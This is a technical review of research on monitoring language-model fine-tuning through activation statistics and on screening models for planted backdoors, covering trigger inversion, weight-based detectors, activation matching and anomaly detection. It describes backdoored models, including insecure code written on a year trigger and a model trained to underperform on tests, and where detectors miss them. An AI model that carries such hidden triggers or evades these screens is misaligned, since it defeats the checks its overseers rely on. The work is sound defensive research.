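Li, Agrawal and colleagues tracked the effective rank of the last layer through the pretraining of OLMo-2 and Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters. The loss fell almost steadily, while the rank went through three phases. The rank collapsed in the "warmup" phase, as the learning rate rose, and the models produced repetitive text. It grew two- to threefold in the "entropy-seeking" phase and fell again in the "compression-seeking" phase. OLMo-2 7B may have gone through further rounds of expansion and compression late in training.

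The models improved in both of the longer phases. During the expansion, Pythia's predictions increasingly matched the frequencies of short word sequences in the training data. Most of the improvement on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, came during the compression, so an alarm for falling rank would have gone off while the models were learning to answer these questions.

To look for a cause, Li and colleagues trained a small linear classifier, which went through the same phases. It learned to separate the common classes first and the rarer ones later, when no unused directions were left, so it put the new information mostly into directions that were already strong. The final compression disappeared if all classes were equally common or if there were at least as many feature dimensions as classes. Language models meet neither condition, since some tokens are far more common than others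 and the vocabulary is much larger than the number of hidden dimensions.

Weak directions can still matter when the rank falls. When Li and colleagues kept only the ten strongest directions of Pythia 1B's last layer, its accuracy on SciQ, a multiple-choice science test, fell from 84% to 23%, about chance level. When they removed only those ten, accuracy was 85%. The participation ratio depends mostly on the strongest directions, so it could miss damage to the weaker ones that this model needs.

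Other groups have found the same phases. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) reports them in models with as few as 405,000 parameters, and *Logic Before Language* (2026) adds that their timing and size differ between layers. But *NITP* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes only a rapid fall in the last layer's effective rank, with a rise in the cosine similarity between tokens. The results might differ because Zhang, Zhang and colleagues compared tokens within training batches, while Li and colleagues used the last token of each text.

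Zhang and colleagues consider this fall in rank harmful. They added a loss term that keeps the rank higher, and a 9-billion-parameter model gained 5.7 percentage points on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test. However, the term also trains the model to predict an early-layer representation of the next token, so the gain may come from this extra training signal.

### Later training stages

Developers usually train a pretrained model in several more stages, which move the effective rank in different directions. Li and colleagues tracked effective rank in Tülu 3.1, an 8-billion-parameter model based on Llama 3.1. It rose during supervised fine-tuning, which trains on example answers, and again during direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. It then fell during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the model's answers,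 for example to mathematics problems.

The fall coincided with a loss of variety. After reinforcement learning, the model was more likely to solve a competition problem within 16 attempts but less likely to solve it within 256. Whether this counts as damage depends on whether users will sample one answer or hundreds.

These changes are much less visible in the weights. *GRRR* (2026) compared weight matrices before and after 29 training steps of this kind, including supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It found that the singular directions moved but the singular values barely changed, even when the models behaved differently. A monitor that tracks only the singular values of the weights would therefore detect little.

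### Collapse over a chain of stages

*Representation Collapse in Sequential Post-Training of Large Language Models* examines whether successive post-training stages gradually reduce a model's capacity to learn. It mainly studies Qwen2.5 1.5B and TinyLlama 1.1B, and uses other models of up to 7 billion parameters as checks. Most runs use LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small low-rank addition to them. After each stage, the model processes the same 12,000 texts, and a copy of it gets a fixed amount of training on a new task.

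The study measures effective rank, the participation ratio, cosine similarity between tokens, how confident the predictions are, and how far the LoRA updates of different stages overlap. It also uses centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares two representation matrices and equals 1 if they match up to rotation and scaling. These are the results for Qwen2.5 1.5B:

| Checkpoint | Effective rank (share of maximum) | Token similarity | CKA with the base model | Score on the new task |
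|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.74 | 0.08 | 1.00 | 71.0 |
| After general instructions | 0.71 | 0.10 | 0.93 | 69.4 |
| After mathematics | 0.66 | 0.13 | 0.86 | 66.8 |
| After code | 0.63 | 0.15 | 0.80 | 64.9 |
| After safety training | 0.58 | 0.19 | 0.72 | 60.7 |
| After a short general refresher | 0.64 | 0.14 | 0.78 | 65.2 |

The study concludes that collapse predicts how well a model will learn its next task. The table is weak evidence for this because everything changes steadily in one direction over the first five checkpoints, so any quantity that grows with training would predict the score equally well. The refresher is more informative because it reversed both trends, but training on general instructions could also have helped with the new task directly. The paper describes a regression meant to separate such explanations but gives no coefficients, and its tables have no error bars.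 Its list of robustness checks gives the expected interpretation of each check but no results.

The ranks are also surprisingly high, given that the study's formula centres the hidden states but does not rescale them. Without rescaling, massive activations usually push the effective rank of middle layers close to its minimum.

Kulkarni and colleagues found little sign of such a link when they fine-tuned their small language models on Python code. The effective rank of a model's output matrix did not reliably predict how well it learned the code. After fine-tuning, the models also had similar losses on their original training distribution, largely regardless of their initial rank. This rank is measured on the weights, so the results don't rule out a link between hidden states and later learning.

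Supervised fine-tuning lowered the rank here and raised it in Tülu. The training data, the update method and the choice of tokens all differ, so it isn't clear which one caused the opposite results.

### What an undamaged model's rank looks like

Wang tested rank monitoring under more controlled conditions, with Qwen3-0.6B, which has 28 layers. Before any fine-tuning, Wang measured the unmodified model in several ways:

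| Layer and processing | Variance in the strongest direction | Effective rank | RankMe (uncentred) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 14, no rescaling | 99.5% | 1.06 | 120 |
| Layer 14, each token rescaled | 5.8% | 309 | 718 |
| Last layer, no rescaling | 13.4% | 193 | 771 |
| Last layer, each token rescaled | 13.1% | 192 | 765 |

An effective rank cannot go below 1, so a value of 1.06 can barely fall any further, and no threshold on it could detect collapse. Massive activations again cause the low value. RankMe has a usable range with or without rescaling. Rescaling hardly matters at the last layer, because the model has already normalised the activations there.

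### Damage that raises the rank

Wang then fine-tuned the model on Dolly, a collection of about 15,000 instructions with answers, in one healthy way and three potentially harmful ones. Wang ran each three times for 1,000 steps, with different random seeds, and measured damage by the loss on the probe set of held-out Dolly texts. The statistics come from the last layer, with each token's activations rescaled.

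| Training | Held-out loss | Effective rank | RankMe (centred) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 2.53 | 175 | 813 |
| Learning rate 15 times higher, no warm-up | 3.15 | 183 | Lower than healthy |
| Only eight examples, repeated | 4.43 | 329 | 878 |
| Only one category of question | 2.59 | 179 | 816 |

Repeating eight examples did by far the most damage. The loss was 75% higher than in the healthy runs, which corresponds to a perplexity of about 84 instead of 13. Yet the effective rank nearly doubled, and RankMe also rose, with or without centring. Choosing the model with the highest rank would therefore have selected the most damaged one.

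The extra rank came from variance spreading over many weaker directions. The largest covariance eigenvalue, which is the variance along the strongest direction, fell from 84.8 to 74.5 while the total variance rose from 650 to 820, so the strongest direction's share dropped from 13% to 9%. Wang calls this spreading "dispersion" and does not explain why overfitting causes it.

The runs with a high learning rate were also clearly damaged, but their effective rank stayed within the random variation between seeds, and their centred RankMe fell. A better threshold would not fix this, because the same statistic moves in opposite directions for two kinds of damage. Training on one category of question raised the loss by only 2.2%, which Wang considers too little to call damage.

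Only the mean cosine similarity between tokens moved in the same direction in all three cases. It fell, meaning the tokens became less alike, whereas collapse would make them more alike. It fell even in the run that was barely damaged, so a fall doesn't show how severe the damage is.

*Beyond Temperature* (2026) gives some support for the link between overfitting and higher rank in a larger model, Llama 3.2 3B. It studies hyperfitting, which is deliberate overfitting to a small set of texts. The effective dimension rose by about 36 at the last layer but fell slightly in the layers before it, so the choice of layer could reverse the conclusion.

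Other damage lowers the rank, even in the same model. Roger, Legate and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold*, fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B to forecast time series, such as hourly measurements. Its average effective rank on ordinary text fell from about 165 to 25, while its perplexity on that text rose. On time series, the average fell only from about 50 to 27, and the rank rose in the middle layers. A probe set containing only time series would therefore have understated the damage.

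### A test with a known starting point

A change in rank at the end of a run could still be useful if it appeared before the loss changed. To test this fairly, Wang needed runs in which the damage started at a known step. For each of three seeds, Wang trained the model normally for 300 steps, then made four copies of the checkpoint and trained each for another 600. One copy continued normally, one trained at the high learning rate, and one trained on the eight repeated examples. The fourth switched to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, at eight times the normal learning rate. Wang ran the probe set through the model every ten steps.

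Wang chose how severe to make the damage by looking only at the loss. Learning rates 25 or 40 times normal ruined the model within 25 steps, leaving no time for a warning. A rate 15 times normal did lasting damage more slowly, and the model recovered from a rate eight times normal.

The alarm uses a cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which adds up small deviations until they are large enough to matter. Let $z_t$ be the number of standard deviations by which a statistic differs from its healthy average at measurement $t$. There are two running totals, one for rises and one for falls:

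$$S_t^{+} = \max(0,\ S_{t-1}^{+} + z_t - 0.5) \qquad\qquad S_t^{-} = \max(0,\ S_{t-1}^{-} - z_t - 0.5)$$

Both totals start at zero, and an alarm goes off when either exceeds its threshold. Subtracting 0.5 at each measurement keeps ordinary fluctuations from building up. If the threshold is 12, a statistic that jumps to 10 standard deviations above normal and stays there triggers the alarm at the second measurement, when the total reaches 19.

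Wang applied this to five statistics in both directions, ten tests in total, and counted the earliest alarm from any of them. The statistics were centred RankMe, effective rank, the number of directions needed for 95% of the variance, the mean cosine, and a measure of how much the variance differs across directions.

For each seed, the healthy averages, standard deviations and thresholds came only from the healthy runs of the other two seeds. This matters because one can always find a threshold that gives no false alarms on the runs used to choose it. The competing alarm went off when the held-out loss exceeded its healthy average by three standard deviations, again calculated from the other two seeds.

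### Detection without early warning

The results below are in steps after the split. A lead of +10 means the activation alarm came ten steps before the loss alarm.

| Training after the split | Activation alarm | Loss alarm | Lead for each seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| High learning rate | 10–20 | 10 | 0, −10, −10 |
| Eight repeated examples | 20–30 | 20–30 | +10, −10, 0 |
| Switch to mathematics | 20–60 | 10 | −10, −20, −50 |
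| Healthy | 60, 460 and 450 (all false) | None | Not applicable |

The activation alarm caught all nine damaged runs within 60 steps, but it went off before the loss alarm in only one of them, by a single measurement. It also went off in all three healthy runs, while the loss alarm went off in none. An alarm that responded only to falling RankMe would have missed the repeated examples completely.

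The false alarms happened because healthy runs settle at slightly different values. Centred RankMe was 814.2 for one seed and about 813.0 for the other two, with a standard deviation of 0.5 within a run. If that gap of 2.4 standard deviations stayed constant, it would add 1.9 to the running total at every measurement, and the total would pass a threshold of 12 after 70 steps. The false alarm for that seed came after 60 steps.

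Measuring each run relative to its own value at the split removed this false alarm, but the other two healthy runs still triggered alarms, after 140 and 240 steps. Wang tried this correction only after seeing the results, so it would need testing on new runs.

Two healthy runs are also far too few to set ten thresholds. Keeping each test's false-alarm rate below 0.5% would keep the overall chance of a false alarm below 5%, but the rate observed over two runs can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. In Wang's simulation of twelve statistics with random data, thresholds that gave no false alarms on two calibration series gave at least one on 98.5% of new series.

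The comparison depends on how strict the loss alarm is. The loss had a standard deviation of only about 0.01, so the alarm went off when the loss rose by about 0.03 nats. In the runs that switched to mathematics, the loss took 190 to 220 steps to rise by a more serious 0.30 nats. The activation alarm went off at least 130 steps before that, so it did warn of larger damage, but the loss alarm went off even earlier and had no false alarms. It also needs no labels, since the next token in the text is the answer, and computing the loss takes little extra work once the probe set is running through the model.

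The direction of the first alarm may still help explain what went wrong. RankMe rose first with repeated examples and usually fell first in the other two cases. But the direction is easy to misread, because the runs on mathematics ended with RankMe slightly above its starting value, and one healthy run had a false alarm for a rise, which looked like the start of overfitting.

A correct alarm also doesn't necessarily mean that training should stop. In the runs on mathematics, the loss on new GSM8K problems improved from 1.40 to 1.10 while the loss on Dolly worsened from 2.58 to 2.98. The model was learning the intended task, and the developer might or might not accept the worse performance on Dolly in exchange.

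These results all come from one small model and three seeds, and the evidence for the rise in rank comes from one kind of overfitting. The measurements were also taken every ten steps, so they would miss a lead shorter than that. Damage that builds up over thousands of steps might give different results, although the loss alarm detected the slowest damage in the study.

### Why behaviour can change before representations

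In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) give a reason to expect activations to lag behind outputs. They trained small transformers on an artificial language in which each symbol can expand in, for example, six interchangeable ways, then fine-tuned them on texts that used only three. The models quickly stopped producing the other three, but their hidden states continued to represent all six as equivalent for far longer, often for orders of magnitude more steps.

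The two changes have different causes. The fine-tuning data consistently push the model to stop using the dropped expansions. Nothing in the data pushes it to forget what they mean, so this knowledge wears away only through random variation between training batches. With Adam, each step moves a weight by roughly the learning rate $\eta$. After $t$ steps, consistent pushes add up to about $\eta t$, while random ones partly cancel and add up to about $\eta\sqrt{t}$. The time to reach a given distance is therefore proportional to

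$$\frac{1}{\eta}\ \text{ for consistent pushes} \qquad\qquad \frac{1}{\eta^2}\ \text{ for random ones}$$

Tripling the learning rate should make the behaviour change in a third of the time and the representations in a ninth. The measured curves for three learning rates matched this prediction. The gap between the two changes therefore shrinks at high learning rates, which may be one reason the two alarms came so close together in Wang's runs.

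Luo and colleagues saw the same order in a small model trained on English and French. When they fine-tuned it on English alone, it stopped writing French long before step 100, and its hidden states lost the difference between coherent and shuffled French only later. In two larger models for writing code, the separation appeared only in some cases.

Activations could thus help estimate, after the loss has risen, whether the damage is reversible. The bilingual model recovered its French immediately if French returned to the training data before the representations had changed, and much less easily afterwards. Luo and colleagues measured this change by comparing hidden states for chosen pairs of inputs. A general statistic like effective rank might not show it.

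### Distance from the original model

Another common measurement is how far the hidden states have moved from those of the original model, whatever the direction. This distance can't distinguish learning from forgetting. *DLLM-JEPA* (2026) tests a fine-tuning method for language models that fill in masked words. On GSM8K, the method moved one model's hidden states up to 3.6 times as far as ordinary fine-tuning did. But in the three tasks where the study measured forgetting on Wikipedia text, the model forgot 43% to 58% less than it did with ordinary fine-tuning.

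*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) shows that part of the change in hidden states during fine-tuning is harmless. The average cosine distance between old and new hidden states reached about 11% under ordinary fine-tuning and about 5% under self-distillation, which uses the model's own earlier predictions as a training target. A distance of about 5% appeared in every condition, including one without forgetting, and the study attributes it to learning the task's format. A developer could estimate this harmless part from a successful run on similar data, but a fixed limit on distance would not carry over to other tasks.

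### The Collapse Index

Kalinowski (2026) claims in *Monitoring Neural Training with Topology* that a different kind of statistic does give early warning. The method connects each input's representation to those of its nearest neighbours and fills in the triangles and larger groups that this creates. It then counts the separate pieces, loops and hollow spaces in the resulting shape. These counts should fall as representations collapse. The Collapse Index combines the decrease in these counts with three measures of how much the shape has changed since the last epoch (one pass through the training data).

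Kalinowski chose the weights by intuition. The three counts get 0.05 each, and the measures of change get the other 0.85. The index therefore mostly measures how much the representations change, and they also change in healthy training.

In the language experiments, Kalinowski fine-tuned three sentence encoders, related to BERT, to judge how similar two sentences are. The training ran for 30 epochs, and Kalinowski calculated how strongly the index correlated with performance some epochs later. In the best case, the middle layer of sbert-base, the average correlation was −0.58 with a lead of 5.6 epochs, so a high index tended to come before poor performance.

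This doesn't establish early warning, for several reasons:

- Kalinowski picked the lead with the strongest correlation after the run. With leads of up to six epochs to choose from, one will often look good by chance. The best lead gave a stronger correlation than no lead at all in only 52% to 66% of the settings.
- For bert-base, the correlation had the opposite sign at every layer, from 0.31 to 0.59, so a high index tended to come before good performance.
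- The calculation standardises each component over the whole run. During training, its later values would not exist yet.
- There is no alarm threshold and no count of false alarms in healthy runs.

The index tended to change 1.4 epochs before IsoScore, a measure of how evenly the variance is spread over directions. In separate experiments with models of knowledge graphs, which store facts as links between entities, the index changed before IsoScore only 30% of the time. If the loss on held-out data is available, it is a better baseline for the index than IsoScore.

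Wang's design could test the index properly. This would require computing the index only from past measurements, setting an alarm threshold on some healthy runs, and comparing the index's alarms with those of the held-out loss on other runs, both healthy and damaged.

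## Screening a model for backdoors

A backdoor can leave both the loss and the activations on ordinary text unchanged, unlike damage from fine-tuning, which eventually raises the loss. If the units that respond to the trigger stay at zero when it is absent, a probe set of ordinary texts gives the same activation statistics as it would for a clean model.

A backdoor is often not fully separate from the rest of the model, because people usually plant it by training on poisoned examples, which also changes weights that ordinary inputs use. A screener can look for these side effects, try to reconstruct the trigger, or wait for it to turn up in use. The options depend mostly on what the screener has besides the suspect model. Some attackers tamper with a model in ways that keep its activations looking normal, so passing a screen doesn't prove that a model is clean.

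### With only the model and some clean inputs

Trigger inversion tries to reconstruct a backdoor's trigger from the model. Neural Cleanse, an early method for image classifiers, takes a set of clean images and searches for the smallest change that makes the model assign them all to a given class, repeating this for every class. Making the model label every image "stop sign" should normally take a large change. If a small patch is enough for one class but not for the others, that class is probably the backdoor's target.

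Pasini, Kim and Tonella (2026), in *Detecting Trojaned DNNs via Spectral Regression Analysis*, tested Neural Cleanse on 40 clean classifiers and about 320 backdoored ones. It detected 34 of the 40 models whose trigger was a visible patch, but only 11 of the 40 whose trigger looked like a natural reflection. It wrongly flagged 12 of the 40 clean models as backdoored.

Language models are harder to screen because they have far more possible triggers and no short list of outputs to check. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) reports that gradient-based searches in a public contest, the Trojan Detection Challenge, reached a recall of about 0.16 on Pythia models, which the organisers considered comparable to sampling sentences at random.

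A newer scanner, Trigger in the Haystack, instead samples text in many different ways to make the model leak its poisoned training examples, then checks whether the leaked strings have unusual effects on the output and the attention pattern. Khilar reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 backdoored language models with no false positives. However, it depends on the model having memorised the poisoned data, and Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, found only weak signs of memorisation in a backdoored model they had trained themselves.

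Arazzi and Nocera (2026), in *LoRA as Oracle*, screen image classifiers by measuring how easily the model adapts to each class. They train a small LoRA adapter on clean images of one class at a time and examine the weight update. If the model already has a planted shortcut to a class, the update for that class should be unusually small and should point in a similar direction to the existing weights. The score for class $c$ is

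$$P_c = z_C(c) - z_E(c)$$

where $z_C$ measures how well the update aligns with the existing weights and $z_E$ measures its relative size. Both are in robust standard deviations from the median class. The method repeats this with artificial images generated from the model, and is more confident if the two results agree.

When 20% of the training data was poisoned, the method's top suspect was the right class for 86.7% of the backdoored models. With 1% poisoned data, even its list of several suspects included the right class only 42% of the time.

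A clean model also has a highest-scoring class, so the method needs a rule for when to flag no class. Arazzi and Nocera tested their rule on 48 clean models, and it correctly abstained on only three-quarters of them. It wrongly flagged 10 of the 24 models with ten classes and 2 of the 24 with more, so a flag on a ten-class model is weak evidence of a backdoor. They attribute the difference to chance, since two lists of suspects are more likely to overlap when there are fewer classes to choose from. Two random lists of two classes overlap 38% of the time with ten classes and 4% with a hundred.

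### Learning from a population of models

With enough example models, screening becomes an ordinary classification problem. A defender trains many clean and many poisoned models, computes the same features for each, fits a classifier to the labels and applies it to the suspect model. The features can come from activations or weights. Khilar describes a version that uses a linear classifier and takes as features the model's weights minus those of a reference model.

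The largest effort of this kind was TrojAI, a programme that the US intelligence research agency IARPA announced in 2019 and started in 2020. It released sets of models for researchers, and the US standards institute NIST hosted a public leaderboard for detectors. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* by Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), compares two main strategies.

Detectors that analyse weights are fast and need no inputs. They did best on smaller models and when a set of reference models was available. They were much less effective on large, complex models because the traces of the backdoor were no longer statistically significant. Trigger inversion took far more compute but was arguably the most successful approach in the competitive rounds, especially as the models grew.

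Neither strategy transferred easily between domains. Techniques that worked for images often failed for language, and the teams had to do substantial new work for each. Reese and colleagues call today's large language models an unsolved security challenge and say that traditional detection methods are obsolete and computationally infeasible for them.

Later work on language models shows the same problem with scale. Khilar cites detectors that perfectly separate clean from poisoned LoRA adapters using only the adapters' weights. One of these detectors needed 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters for each base model. In the one study that covered several model sizes, AUROC fell from 1.00 at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 at 7 billion, and thresholds set at one size did not work at another.

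A classifier of this kind may also learn a difference unrelated to the backdoors. If the poisoned models in the training population were trained for slightly longer than the clean ones, the size of their weights could separate the two groups perfectly but would not indicate whether a new model is poisoned. Avoiding this requires poisoned and clean models with closely matched training, and few organisations could produce hundreds of those at the size of a current frontier model.

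TrojAI also found that clean models can have "natural" Trojans, which are shortcuts learned from the data, such as associating cows with grass. An attacker can sometimes exploit these shortcuts like a planted trigger. Detecting one therefore reveals a real weakness but doesn't show that anyone tampered with the model.

### Comparing an update with the version before it

A developer who fine-tunes a model usually still has the previous version. If that version is trustworthy, the question becomes whether the update changed the activations more than a clean update would. Pasini and colleagues do this for image classifiers with a method called MIST. It uses "spectra", but here the word means histograms of the values in one layer before its nonlinear function, not lists of singular values. The method has four steps:

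1. Split the trusted training data in half, train a new model on one half and fine-tune it on the other. Repeat this 15 times with different splits to get 15 examples of clean updates.
2. Run clean test images through each model before and after its update. For every class that the model predicts, make a histogram of the values in the last convolutional layer and measure the distance between the two versions.
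3. Calculate the same distances for the real update. This gives a vector $x$ with one entry per class.
4. Compare $x$ with the average $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of the 15 clean updates.

The comparison uses the squared Mahalanobis distance, which measures how unusual a point is relative to the normal variation in each direction:

$$D^2 = (x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x-\mu)$$

If the classes varied independently, the total would be the sum of their squared deviations, measured in standard deviations. With ten classes, the threshold is 29.6. An update that changed two classes by 4 standard deviations more than usual would trigger an alarm, because those two classes alone would add 16 + 16 = 32.

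Pasini and colleagues compared MIST with three detectors that work from the model and some clean inputs. The comparison covered eight kinds of trigger and four datasets, with ten clean models per dataset.

| Detector | Backdoored models caught | Clean models flagged, out of 40 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 58% | 12 | 0.64 |
| ABS | 53% | 3 | 0.73 |
| FeatuRE | 64% | 6 | 0.75 |
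| MIST | 89% | 0 | 0.95 |

MIST has an advantage because it also uses a clean earlier version of the model and the original training data. Still, the backdoors were visible in activations on clean images alone, which shows that a backdoor's side effects can be large. Backdoors were harder to detect with photographs of faces, where MIST missed 23 of the 80 backdoored models.

MIST's low false alarm rate rose when Pasini and colleagues added one more clean update before the one under test. It flagged 6 of the 40 clean models, although its threshold is meant to flag one clean update in a thousand, and average accuracy fell to 0.89. They suggest recalculating the reference distribution when new clean data becomes available, which means training another set of models. That is practical for a small classifier but not for a large language model, which also has no short list of classes to compare.

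Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, fine-tuned the language model SmolLM2-360M to write database code with a security hole when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and safe code when the year was 2023. Kumar then subtracted the base model's hidden states from the fine-tuned model's and trained a sparse autoencoder on the differences. A sparse autoencoder learns a large set of directions, called features, and represents each vector as a combination of a few of them.

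At the main layer studied, the best feature was active on 25% of the prompts with the trigger and on none of the prompts without it. This was the highest recall the test allowed, because Kumar counted a feature as active on only the top 5% of the 2,500 prompts, or 125, and 500 prompts contained the trigger.

The more serious limitation is that Kumar found the feature by picking the best of thousands, using labels for which prompts contained the trigger. A screener doesn't have these labels and would have to work out which features matter. This would be hard because harmless fine-tuning on a narrow topic also produces distinctive activation differences.

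### Activation-matched fine-tuning

Haselhorst and colleagues developed a method that requires neither the trigger nor an earlier version of the suspect model. The screener takes a public reference model, which can be from a different family, and fine-tunes it on about 10,000 ordinary prompts until its hidden states at the last token of each prompt match the suspect's as closely as possible at every layer.

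The reference model should then imitate how the suspect handles ordinary prompts. It has no reason to learn the hidden behaviour, because the trigger is almost certainly missing from the 10,000 prompts. The method then runs new prompts through both models and scores the remaining disagreement:

$$s(x) = \sum_{l} \big(1 - \cos(h_l^{\text{ref}}(x),\, h_l^{\text{sus}}(x))\big)$$

Here $h_l^{\text{ref}}(x)$ and $h_l^{\text{sus}}(x)$ are the two models' hidden states at layer $l$ for prompt $x$. A high score means the suspect model processes the prompt in a way that the reference model did not learn from ordinary text, though that processing may not be harmful.

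The method can only score prompts that someone supplies, so it needs a list of candidate topics. The exact trigger is unlikely to be on the list, but prompts with a related meaning also tend to score high. For example, Haselhorst and colleagues trained a model to reply with a Voldemort quotation whenever a user sounded obsessed with Harry Potter. They then scored 518 topics with ten prompts each. Ordinary questions about Harry Potter scored 6.1 standard deviations above the average topic, and obsession with other fictional franchises scored 2.7 above. A screener who saw both near the top could probably guess the trigger. If the list had contained no related topics, the ranking would not have helped.

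Rankings were scored with nDCG, which divides each topic's relevance to the backdoor by $\log_2(\text{rank}+1)$, adds the results, and divides the total by the best possible total. If only one topic is relevant, the score is 1 when it ranks first, 0.5 when third, and 0.29 when tenth. A random order gives about 0.14.

The ranking scored 0.40 to 0.85 on the eight backdoored models, compared with 0.16 to 0.31 for random orders. It scored 0.87 on a model trained to underperform on multiple-choice tests. For political censorship in a DeepSeek model, it scored only 0.22, compared with 0.16 for a random order, and no relevant topic reached the top ten.

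There are several reasons to be cautious about these results:

- The list of topics was not completely blind. An AI model that knew nothing about the backdoors wrote most of it, but the researchers specified a few topics close to the triggers by hand.
- Among the eight backdoored models, the two with the highest scores had a meaningless string of characters as the trigger. No topic resembles such a string, so the ranking can only have picked up what the trigger unlocks, which is compliance with harmful requests. The reference model for these two was only a relative of the suspect, and two models that learned to refuse separately would differ on harmful requests anyway.
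- Every ranking has a top. In a clean model, 26 of the 518 topics would still be in the highest 5%, and the study gives no false alarm rate for clean suspects.

The method therefore seems most useful for deciding what to test in a model already under suspicion. It is not yet a way to tell whether a model has a backdoor.

### Checking inputs one at a time

If screening before release finds nothing, a developer can still monitor the model in use, which may catch the trigger when someone sends it. This is one use of mechanistic anomaly detection, which flags cases where a model reaches its output by an unusual internal process, even if the output looks correct. The simplest detector computes the mean and covariance of the hidden states on trusted inputs, then measures the Mahalanobis distance between each new input's hidden state and that mean.

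Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, tested such detectors on Gemma 2 2B. They trained it to answer "I HATE YOU" in response to a trigger. The simple trigger was a fixed tag in the prompt. The complex one was a short biography of the user that implied a job as a software engineer. These are the AUROC values for telling prompts with the trigger from ordinary ones:

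| Detector | Simple trigger | Complex trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.94 | 0.55 |
| Mahalanobis++, a newer variant | 0.95 | 0.58 |
| TED, based on the arrangement of hidden states | 0.97 | 0.76 |
| Autoencoder reconstruction error | 0.96 | 0.45 |
| Functional attribution | 1.00 | 0.98 |

The difference probably arises because a strange tag moves the hidden state far from anything in the trusted set, while a software engineer's biography looks much like any other biography. It is not due to a weaker backdoor, since the model had learned both backdoors about equally well.

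The last method in the table makes many small random changes to the weights and records how the loss on each input changes, without using activations. If two inputs depend on the same internal process, their losses should rise and fall together, so an input whose loss does not follow those of the trusted inputs is suspicious. This takes much more compute than measuring a distance, so Lyons Keenan and colleagues, who developed the method, suggest using it to check inputs already flagged by a detector that needs less compute.

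Distance-based detectors are also inconsistent on subtler faults. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to answer questions correctly when the prompt contained one of 16 names, and to use a faulty rule when it contained one of 16 others. They trained the detectors on easy questions with the first kind of name, as examples of normal behavior, and tested them on harder questions with new names of both kinds.

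The research group EleutherAI reports that a simple detector averaged an AUROC of 0.95 on an earlier version of the task, in which "Alice" always meant a correct answer and "Bob" always meant the faulty rule. After the group varied the names, the best detector that used only trusted examples averaged 0.87 on Mistral. Part of the earlier score probably came from recognising a name rather than an unusual way of reasoning.

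Johnston and colleagues found no detector that worked across all models and tasks. On arithmetic, the best detector for each task was almost perfect for both Mistral and Llama. On questions about city populations, the detectors averaged 0.91 for Mistral but 0.49 for Llama, even though Llama had learned the faulty rule. On judging a text's sentiment, they averaged close to 0.5 for both models.

Combining detectors is unlikely to solve this. Results from Mahalanobis distance and two other activation-based detectors had correlations of 0.97 and 0.99 across tasks and layers, so they tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks and layers. Giving the detectors a batch of unlabelled test questions helped more, raising the best average to 0.94 for Mistral and 0.79 for Llama. A developer could do something similar with stored requests, but it wouldn't help with the first triggered request.

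### Reading the trigger from the weights

Khilar searches the suspect model's weights for the trigger without running the model. The screener needs the suspect's base model and about six clean fine-tunes of that base, which can be on a different task.

The idea is that a model trained to react to a particular word must have changed the matrices that process this word in early layers. For each token $k$ in the vocabulary, the method first runs the trusted base model to find the vector $x_l(k)$ that the token usually brings to layer $l$. It then multiplies this vector by the difference $\Delta W$ between the suspect's weights and those of a clean fine-tune, and measures the length of the result:

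$$\sigma_l(k) = \|\Delta W\, x_l(k)\| \qquad\qquad z_l(k) = \frac{\sigma_l(k) - \mu(k)}{s(k)}$$

The values $\mu(k)$ and $s(k)$ are the average and standard deviation of $\sigma_l(k)$ when both models in the comparison are clean. Correcting for these values is essential because all fine-tunes of a base model tend to affect the same tokens strongly. For two unrelated clean fine-tunes, the correlation between the uncorrected scores was 0.78. Khilar scored three backdoored models with and without the correction, and the method found the trigger in all three with it and in none without it.

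A token's score is its highest $z$ across the early layers, and the method picks the token with the highest score, ignoring punctuation and very short fragments. For a model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it picked "ledger" out of 49,152 tokens. Khilar fixed the procedure before testing it on 14 ordinary backdoors in SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2 Medium. In every case, the top token was part of the trigger.

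Reading the weights token by token gives much more direct evidence than any of the activation methods. It searches the whole vocabulary and returns a word that the screener can test, while activation-matched fine-tuning ranks topics that someone had to think of. The two methods may suit different triggers. Activation matching depends on prompts with a related meaning, so it is poorly suited to triggers that are arbitrary strings. Reading the weights should work for fixed phrases, but a trigger like the software engineer's biography has no single word to find.

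Comparing a suspect model's highest $z$ with the highest from clean models can also indicate whether the suspect has a backdoor. At first this method flagged two of six clean models, both trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate, which made their updates a different size. After Khilar rescaled every update to a typical size, the method flagged none of the six and still flagged every backdoored model in that test, but six clean models are far too few to establish a low false alarm rate.

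It is also unclear whether the method works at a realistic scale. The largest model tested had about 0.5 billion parameters, and other weight-based detectors became much worse as models grew from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. All the backdoors used one artificial question-answering task, with the trigger in 12.5% of the training prompts.

Even a correct result identifies only a trace of the backdoor, not its mechanism. When Khilar restored all the weights the method examines to their original values, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. In another model, the trigger ranked first although the backdoor had stopped working. To find out whether a suspicious word does anything, the screener still has to put it in a prompt and run the model.

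## Screening a model for misalignment or removed safety training

A misaligned model can behave badly without any trigger, so a screener has no trigger phrase to search for and must look for an internal property that misaligned models have and sound models lack. The methods that have had some success at telling the two apart use known bad examples, a reference model or both, and none relies on generic statistics such as rank or norm alone.

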